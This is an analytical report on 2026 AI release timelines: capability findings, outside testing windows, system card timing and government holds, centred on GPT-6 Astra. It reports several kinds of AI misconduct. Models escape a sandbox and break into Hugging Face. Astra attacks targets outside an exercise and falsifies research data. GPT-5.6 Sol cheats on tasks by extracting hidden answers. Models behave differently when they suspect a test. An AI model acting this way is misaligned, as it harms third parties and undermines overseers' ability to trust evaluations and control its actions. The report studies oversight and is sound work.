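OpenAI's best-known result is GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code and the official repair, and has to build a working attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers look for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of the attacker's choice. If any of five attempts runs such commands, the flaw scores 100%. Otherwise, its score is the number of different signs seen, divided by 16. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws, so Astra's 100% means that it fully succeeded on every flaw in at least one attempt.

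The score is less impressive than it looks, because Astra had probably seen some of the answers. When it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw in one task, it recalled another published flaw and used that instead.

In response, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on these, and OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% to 39% suggests that memory helped a good deal on the older set, although the new flaws may also be harder. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is more worrying for defenders than the perfect score, because neither flaw had a fix.

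In the expert-led tests, OpenAI's specialists supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra worked with up to 64 copies of itself, had access to the targets' source code, and aimed at a widely used browser and the core of an operating system:

- **Browser:** After 29 hours it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The specialists then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some standard protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours.
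- **Operating system:** Within 12 hours it found an unknown flaw and used it to turn an ordinary user account into one with complete control.

These results are the strongest support for the Critical rating, because no earlier publication could have contained the answers. But OpenAI withheld the names of the products to protect their users, so outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were.

An independent test supports a sharp improvement more strongly than it supports the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest class. Irregular saw no successful attack on a *fully* hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on hardened targets, and its specialists reported two successes. The two companies may define "hardened" differently,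 or the long runs with many copies may explain the different results.

The dispute doesn't change the finding date, which is based on OpenAI's doubts of 6 August. Part of the 26 days between those doubts and confirmation was spent gathering more evidence. That work probably included the set of recent V8 flaws, some of which were from August.

### What OpenAI slowed down in August

OpenAI slowed several kinds of work that summer, and only some of the delays followed from the finding about Astra.

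The first pause followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which models under test escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI didn't publish the dates of the pause, but some of it probably fell before 6 August, so not all of it can count as a response to the finding.

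The finding led OpenAI to pause any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. A significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools such as a web browser or a command line. It estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold can't have delayed the September model, but it may have delayed the next one.

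Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over hacking. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview off the market for that reason in April, but that model was already built, while OpenAI slowed work on one still in development. OpenAI's safety policy required safeguards during development for a Critical model, so the company had less discretion than Anthropic, at least on paper.

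OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it never gave the original launch date, so we don't know how many days the finding added. The delay was a week if OpenAI had planned to launch on 27 August. If it had always planned to launch in early September, it may have done the extra safety work within the existing schedule, without making customers wait any longer. The 28 days between the finding and the limited release would be the same in either case, so that figure can't show how long the delay was.

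### One day with the model, longer with its hacking functions

On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI started with businesses to let them address vulnerabilities. Wider paid access began the next day, so the head start for the model itself was about one day.

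One day is too short for a search like OpenAI's browser test, which took 41 hours in total with the usual safeguards off. An approved company that started an equivalent search on the morning of 3 September would still have been waiting for the result when the first ordinary subscribers logged in. It would also have needed time to write, test and distribute a fix.

A few companies had the model earlier. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, refers in the launch announcement to its "early testing" of Astra but gives no dates. Its testing involved checking legal drafts, which doesn't make software safer.

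Defenders have a better head start with the advanced hacking functions, one that is open-ended because OpenAI announced no date for giving those functions to everyone. The version most customers got would review code for security problems and write repairs, but it would refuse to build a working attack to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI reserved such work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through Daybreak in the following weeks.

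That protection also hinders defenders outside the programme. Security teams build working attacks to find out which reported flaws to address first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. A small water company with one IT manager is unlikely to be among the first testers and will have to rely on its software suppliers to find the flaws.

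### The two intervals side by side

| | Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding to limited release | 12 to 42 days | 3 September − 6 August = 28 days |
| Head start with the model | 9 June − 7 April = 63 days | 4 September − 3 September = 1 day |
| Finding to launch | 75 to 105 days | 4 September − 6 August = 29 days |
| Warning period | 75 days from the leak, 63 from the announcement | 4 September − 7 August = 28 days |

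The two cases differ almost entirely in how long defenders had the model before launch. Even if Anthropic reached its conclusion as late as 26 March, approved defenders had a Mythos-class model for 63 of the 75 days before launch. With Astra, defenders did not have the model for 27 of the 28 days of warning.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show that Anthropic is the more patient company. OpenAI launched after both companies had spent months improving their filters, so it may have needed less time. It also faced more pressure from rivals. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models that same week. Defenders had also already spent the summer using Mythos-class models, which may have made another long head start seem less urgent. One case from each company is not enough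 to tell how much each factor contributed to the difference in timing.

The two models are also poor guides to the typical release. They are well documented because their developers held them back and wanted to explain why. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without advance notice, and a company that rushed out a dangerous model would have little reason to publish a timeline. Apart from the leak, nearly all the dates come from the developers. Outsiders have not confirmed that staff access at Anthropic began on 24 February, and they cannot check whether an OpenAI employee suspected Critical ability in July.

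The intervals also don't apply to other dangers. A company can give a model that is good at hacking to the people who maintain vulnerable software, who can use it to fix that software. A health ministry given early access to a model that is good at virology would have nothing so direct to fix.

The time between a finding and release can differ by type of danger, even for one model. Cybersecurity teams had 28 days' notice of what Astra could do, while biosecurity officials had one day. OpenAI reported in the system card on 3 September that Astra had achieved the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test. Because OpenAI already rated earlier models High in biology, the gain crossed no new threshold and prompted no announcement in August.

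## Outside testers' records: how long they had the model

Developers often let outside organisations test a model before launch. The date a tester received the model is a partial check on the developer's own dates. If a tester had a working version four weeks before launch, the developer had one for at least that long.

The check is only partly independent. Many of the dates come from the developers' own system cards. METR publishes its own reports, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff must approve those that draw on confidential information. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI was informally expected to check only for confidential material, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. METR also said that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

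### From three days to four weeks

Most of the table comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post that collects published access times. An AI model did the research and the blogger spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage.

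| Model | Tester | First access | Length of testing | Days, first access to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 6 days | 9 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 3 weeks | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 September 2025 | Under a week | 7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 2 weeks | 15, to METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 November 2025, start of testing | 8 days | 11 |
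| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Not given | One-week window | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | Not given | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Not given | 3 working days | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Not given | One-week window | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 8 days | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Not given | 3 days | Unknown |

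Outside testers who have access to a model for a week may spend less than a week testing it. CAISI's access to Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of trying to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

GPT-5 had the longest testing window. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and gave its preliminary results on 1 August, six days before launch. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*) that OpenAI had given outside testers much more access than usual, and that this allowed a more meaningful evaluation.

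The improvement probably came more from the information METR had than from extra days, since METR had also spent three weeks on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models that spring. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks.

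### Measured against 20 business days

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems, but describes it only as "often necessary".

Twenty business days is four calendar weeks if there are no holidays. Only GPT-5 reaches that figure in the table, with exactly 20 weekdays from 10 July until the day before launch. But METR's testing took only three weeks of that time, and miclchen found no public record of whether METR kept its access to the end. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 covered six weekdays. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20-day benchmark.

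*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a review published in January 2026, concludes that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run public benchmarks and prompt the model in familiar ways, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software that a particular model needs to show its full ability, or repeat tests that failed. The review bases this conclusion on published evaluations and expert discussions, since nobody has run an experiment giving similar teams different amounts of time with the same model.

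The review also assumes that the number of testers stays the same. Ten people might do more in two weeks than two people in four weeks, although some steps have to happen in order. Better access could also make up for some lost time. For instance, a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words needs fewer samples to get a precise result.

Longer testing gives the developer more work to supervise and may delay the launch. A model can also change so much during 20 business days that the results no longer describe the released version. I think this is the best objection to a fixed minimum, because a company could meet the minimum by handing over an early, unrepresentative version. Testers can reduce the problem by starting on an early version and repeating the important tests on a later one. Apollo received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, two days apart, but the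 second came only ten days before launch.

### Three days with a new model

Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time". Twelve days passed between first access and launch, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. Anthropic released the model without the assessment.

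Apollo did report results for Astra, but warned readers not to rely on them. It tested a near-final version for three days. On two of those days, it could read the model's reasoning and had enough capacity for large numbers of runs. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Despite the apparently large improvement, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. One reason was the short time it had with the model. The other was that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings Apollo reported. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

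Three days was therefore enough to run one task 10,000 times. Another 10,000 runs would have made the 0.17% figure more precise, but they wouldn't have shown how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Apollo would have needed a different experiment for that, and a short window leaves no time to design one.

The UK institute did manage to build a new test for Astra, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. The test gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Some of the attacks involved malicious code and fake identities.

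Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. When OpenAI published the card, the institute was still running experiments to measure how much this affected Astra's behaviour. The institute also couldn't finish testing how easily Astra might evade monitoring during long tasks, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI began wider paid access the day after it published the card.

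These unfinished tests concerned how Astra tends to behave and how well people can monitor it, not its hacking skill, so they don't cast doubt on OpenAI's Critical rating. They matter because OpenAI was relying partly on Astra's good behaviour and on monitoring to make a Critical-rated model safe to release.

### Problems that extra days may not solve

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over a somewhat longer period, two weeks, and estimated its *time horizon* at 2 hours 42 minutes. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. To calculate it, METR gives the model a set of software tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's success rates.

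METR then looked for reasons that figure might be too low. Its staff read through failed attempts and identified seven problematic tasks, and leaving these out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. They also tried running the model with OpenAI's own coding software, but couldn't complete a like-for-like comparison during the assessment. More time might have helped them complete it.

More time alone wouldn't have closed other gaps. OpenAI assured METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR relied on these statements without verifying them, and a tester who can only send prompts to a model would struggle to verify them however long the access lasted.

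GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem. It cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- **Counting cheating as failure:** about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- **Discarding the runs with cheating:** 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
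- **Counting cheating as success:** more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. With more time, METR might have rewritten the tasks to make cheating harder.

### From months to days at OpenAI

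In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People familiar with the work told the newspaper that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 launch. One tester said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

The published records broadly fit the newspaper's account. According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before launch. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's card lists 15 days and METR reports three weeks, which would agree if OpenAI counted working days. The testing window for GPT-5 in summer 2025 was longer, so testing times didn't keep shrinking.

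The comparison is loose because the testers did different work. The GPT-4 experts explored the model and gave feedback, whereas METR ran a prepared set of tasks on a particular version. OpenAI's point about efficiency is fair for prepared tests, since no human team could work through 10,000 conversations in three days. It is a less convincing reply to the tester who saw new capabilities emerge after two months, because automation speeds up the tests people have already thought of.

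### Access dates are not finding dates

As with SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, the date outside testers got access doesn't show how much earlier the developer had the model or knew what it could do.

When METR forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become, it assumed that OpenAI could have had a model as capable as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in internal use about 60 days before release. METR had received its first version only 15 days before publishing. The 60 days were a cautious assumption for a worst-case forecast, not a measurement, but they suggest how much of the interval a tester may not see.

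In the clearest example, Astra, OpenAI reached its finding 28 days before the limited release, and Apollo tested the model for three days. Using Apollo's testing time to estimate how long OpenAI had known about the danger would give a figure more than three weeks too short.

The records are more useful for measuring how long a developer had to respond to outsiders' results. OpenAI launched GPT-5 six days after METR's preliminary results, o1-preview three days after METR finished testing it, and GPT-5.5 fourteen days after SecureBio finished testing it. A company can tighten a filter in a few days, but retraining a model and testing it again would usually take longer.

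A developer can postpone a launch, so a short gap is a problem mainly when it is determined to keep the launch date. None of these records shows whether the developer would have waited if the testers had found something worse.

### The tests without dates

The table includes only tests whose length somebody disclosed, and the others could have been longer or shorter. Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, according to miclchen, without saying how many. OpenAI describes tests of Astra by SecureBio and Irregular but doesn't date them, although the tests covered the biological and hacking skills that matter most for the finding.

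Some models get no outside test before release, or none that the public can learn about. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, three of which cover Chinese models that METR tested without the developers' involvement. The list has no report on Astra, and none dated between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, a period that includes the releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. METR did run a broader risk assessment in February and March 2026, and it may have done other work that it hasn't published.

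The public may get no warning even when a test finishes before launch. METR dates its report on GPT-4o to 7 August 2024, 86 days after OpenAI released the model.

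## Publication dates: when system cards appear

For most models, the notice date is the day the system card appears. One subtraction measures how late a card is:

**Card gap** = date of first card − date of general release

If the gap is positive, customers could use the model before the public could read about its tests.

| | Model | General release | First card | Card gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
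| **Before** | Claude Mythos Preview | None | 7 April 2026 | None to count |
| | GPT-5.6 | After a limited preview | With the preview | Negative, size unknown |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | −1 |
| **Same day** | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Launch | 0 |
| | ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
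| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 0 |
| **Late** | Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | 22 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42, perhaps more |
| **None of its own** | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | – |
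| | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None | – |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None | – |

Twelve of these 16 releases are OpenAI's, so the table is a better record of that company than of the industry. Anthropic says it normally publishes system cards on launch day, and a complete list would probably include many more same-day cards.

Grok 4's system card had the longest delay, and the length of that delay is the least certain. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its cloud service, gives the release date as 9 July 2025. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that there was still no card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after release, but xAI labels that date "last updated", so the card may have appeared earlier. At the end of August, however, TIME reported that xAI had still not released a safety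 report for the model. Either TIME overlooked the card, or xAI put it online later than its date suggests and the gap was at least 51 days.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as beating rival models by "meaningful margins". Transformer pointed out that week that Google's announcement didn't mention safety. On 2 April, Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The card appeared two weeks later and was six pages long (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google published detailed test results only on 28 April, 34 days after release, and reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

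Critics called the delay a broken promise. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list the pledges Google had made. At the White House in 2023, it agreed to publish reports, including dangerous-capability tests, for all major releases more powerful than the best existing models. In Seoul in 2024, it promised to disclose capabilities and risk assessments, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the testing. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI, calling the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

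Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and had tested the model before release. Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, said Google had not published a card because the release was "experimental". Doshi said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that Google would publish a card at the production launch.

Google has a reasonable case on timing. The passages that critics quote from the two pledges set no deadline, so a report published three weeks late still meets the requirement to publish. PauseAI partly concedes this in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, which says the late report violates only the "spirit" of the Seoul commitments. According to PauseAI, the explicit violation is that Google wouldn't say whether governments had helped test the model. That charge is harder to answer. Google eventually told TIME that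 it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after the 25 March release.

The claim that the release was limited is also weak. By 3 April, at least 13 days before the card appeared, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

If the tests were complete by 25 March, Google could have published the results that day. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished testing, or that it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until full release. Doshi's account fits the second explanation, but outsiders could not tell which was right. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Google was now offering a model that it said was better, and for more than a month outsiders could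 not check whether it was also better at helping someone build such a weapon.

### How "experimental" and "preview" move the release date

The Gemini card was late, on time or early, depending on which version is treated as the release. It came out 22 days after the "Experimental" version, which anyone could use for free from 25 March. PauseAI dates the "Preview" version to 16 April, the same day as the card. Google was still promising a *final* version then, so the card was early if that version counts as the release.

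PauseAI describes the Experimental and Preview versions as essentially the same model. Kahn and Nolan don't distinguish between them, and write that Google first made the model public as a "preview" three weeks before the card appeared.

Some previews do limit access, as those of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 did. But the Gemini preview was open to ordinary users, so a hospital can't tell from the word "preview" whether an attacker can already get the model. The table therefore counts from the first day that any customer could use a model, whatever the company called the release. The lawmakers asked Google to adopt the same rule, writing that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed" (PauseAI, 2025).

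That rule settles the Gemini case but doesn't help with limited releases. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page card for Mythos Preview without planning any general release. The public could therefore read about the model before using anything like it, which is the best result in the table for outsiders. Yet a critical post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the launch partners' access in the weeks before the card should have counted as a public release under Anthropic's safety policy. The policy didn't define "public release", and a release to a few dozen companies fits neither of the categories it covered, internal use and general availability.

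### Models without a card of their own

OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which do have a system card, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. In effect, OpenAI was relying on a comparison with stronger models it had already tested.

The logic is sound, but OpenAI asked outsiders to take the comparison on trust. "Many benchmarks" may not include the biology and hacking tests that matter here. OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had scored below its risk thresholds. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that outsiders couldn't know whether GPT-4.1 had exceeded them. A one-page table of scores would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

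OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research. Pro scored 58.7% on a hard general exam taken with tools, against 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mahajan and the co-author had noticed the problem with the previous version, GPT-5.2 Pro, after accidentally spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on it instead of on a cheaper model. It did surprisingly well, and they couldn't find an official card to compare the result with.

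They then corrected themselves after readers told them that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs several attempts at a problem and picks the best. On that view, the Thinking card covers Pro, since a model that is safe to deploy should stay safe when someone runs it ten times and keeps the best answer.

That reply depends on how the tests were run. If testers gave Thinking one attempt at each task, they measured something weaker than the Pro version OpenAI was selling. With GPT-5, OpenAI ran its biology tests on Pro as well, because the model was close to the High threshold and extra attempts can raise scores. By March 2026 it already rated GPT-5.4 Thinking High in biology, so a separate card for Pro couldn't have revealed a first crossing into High, though it could have shown how much closer Pro was to Critical. Mahajan and the co-author considered catastrophic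 misuse of Pro highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's filters applied to it too.

Google has also let one document cover several models. In 2025 it told Fortune that it would publish its fuller safety reports "once per model family". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had to supplement the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a report on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, though Google judged that it remained below the company's threshold.

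### What a launch-day card is good for

When a system card published on launch day is the first public notice of a finding, the public has no warning before release. A card as long as the one for Mythos Preview takes about eight hours to read at two minutes a page, so a customer can open an account before a reader finishes it.

Afterwards, a security team can still use the card to learn which kinds of attack have become easier and decide what to repair first. Outsiders can also use it to check whether the company kept its own rules. Within five days of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by leaving out safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model rated High in hacking. The group would have had much less evidence without the card. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that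 could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

This kind of checking depends on the card staying accurate. OpenAI amended the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April, the day after launch, to describe the safeguards for customers who build the model into their own software. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, warned that some of those customers may have assessed the risks using the first version.

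*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of AI documentation, finds that developers rarely update their documents after major changes to a model's capabilities or safeguards, so even a card published promptly can become misleading. When developers do revise a card, a "last updated" date like the one on the Grok 4 card can hide the date of first publication, which makes it harder to measure the time between the model's release and the card's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers print a timeline showing when they ran each test, when they released the results, and who received them at each stage. Outsiders could then calculate both that gap and the date of the finding.

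### Are late cards becoming rarer?

California's disclosure law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets large developers publish their risk summaries at the moment of deployment, so they can comply fully without giving the public advance notice. The law should still make late cards rarer, and at first sight it has. Among releases in the table that had their own card, the card was late for three of the seven from 2025 and none of the six from 2026.

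The comparison is weak, partly because the two years cover different companies. All six of the 2026 cards came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while two of the three late cards in 2025 came from Google and xAI. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, late cards fell from one of five in 2025 to none of six in 2026, which could easily be chance. The one late card, published in February 2025, was for Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports, so OpenAI had returned to launch-day cards long before the law applied. Late cards are also easier to find because journalists write more about missing cards than punctual ones.

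xAI has clearly improved in one respect. The Grok 4 card was its first, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and it has since issued several more. Whether they were on time is less clear. When xAI dated its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November, it described the model as already publicly available, so the card came out on launch day or later. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, but that date alone doesn't show when customers got the model. For Grok 4.5, xAI wrote that the card's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, to show customers where it is most useful. A company could publish a document like that on launch day every time without telling defenders much.

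The newest audits cover what companies disclose but not when, so they don't show when system cards appear. None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index records the date a card appears. The index does show that missing information is still common. Among the main models of nine leading companies, five came with results from tests for biological and hacking risks. The institute found no such results for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, and no details of any for GLM 5.

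Products built on models have even less documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on 30 AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web for a user. Only four had their own system card.

A legal deadline doesn't guarantee publication. On 2 August 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce a rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) estimated that about a third of the required summaries had not been published. These summaries don't cover dangerous capabilities, and some developers may have been only a few weeks late.

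## Laws, government holds and company pauses

California's law lets a company publish its findings and launch the model on the same day. The delays of 2026 came mostly from US officials and the companies themselves. The hold on GPT-5.6 is the only one of these delays that pushed back a public launch by a number of days outsiders can calculate.

| Measure | What it delayed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Limited release, if the developer takes part | 0 to 30 |
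| Suspension of Fable 5 | Nothing before launch; the model went off the market afterwards | 19 |
| Hold on GPT-5.6 | General release | 13 |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 |
| Anthropic's training delay | Start of training for its next model | At least 42 |
| Anthropic's research wait | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 |
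| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | No end date |

It would be meaningless to add these days together because they fall at different steps and affect different models. The table leaves out OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August because the original launch date is unknown.

### Which release the 30 days come before

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners". A model is covered if its hacking skills pass a threshold that the agencies set.

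Those partners are approved organisations that get a model early, so the 30 days come before the limited release, and general release comes later. Some summaries, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, skip this step and place the 30 days before release to the public. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the right sequence, in which the government gets access first, then trusted partners, then everyone else.

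The difference can change the length of the interval by months. If G is the time the government has the model before any partner does, and H is the partners' head start, then

days from federal access to general release = G + H.

If the government takes its full 30 days and partners then get a 63-day head start, as with Mythos-class models, the public gets the model after 93 days. With a one-day head start, as with Astra, the wait is 31 days. If the 30 days came before public release rather than before partner release, the partners' head start would have to fit inside them.

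The order caps G at 30 days and sets no minimum for G or H. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

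Even a full 30 days of federal access may not delay a launch. If a company needs a month to build filters after a finding, officials can test the model during that month. The access delays the launch only if the company would otherwise have been ready sooner.

The order also covers only the danger from hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital therefore can't tell whether the next model will be covered, or how to apply for early access.

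### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or starting date, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It presented the framework to industry the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at that meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

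The White House didn't plan to publish its AI framework. Companies outside the process would not get the details, and nobody had explained whether foreign governments could become trusted partners (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers.

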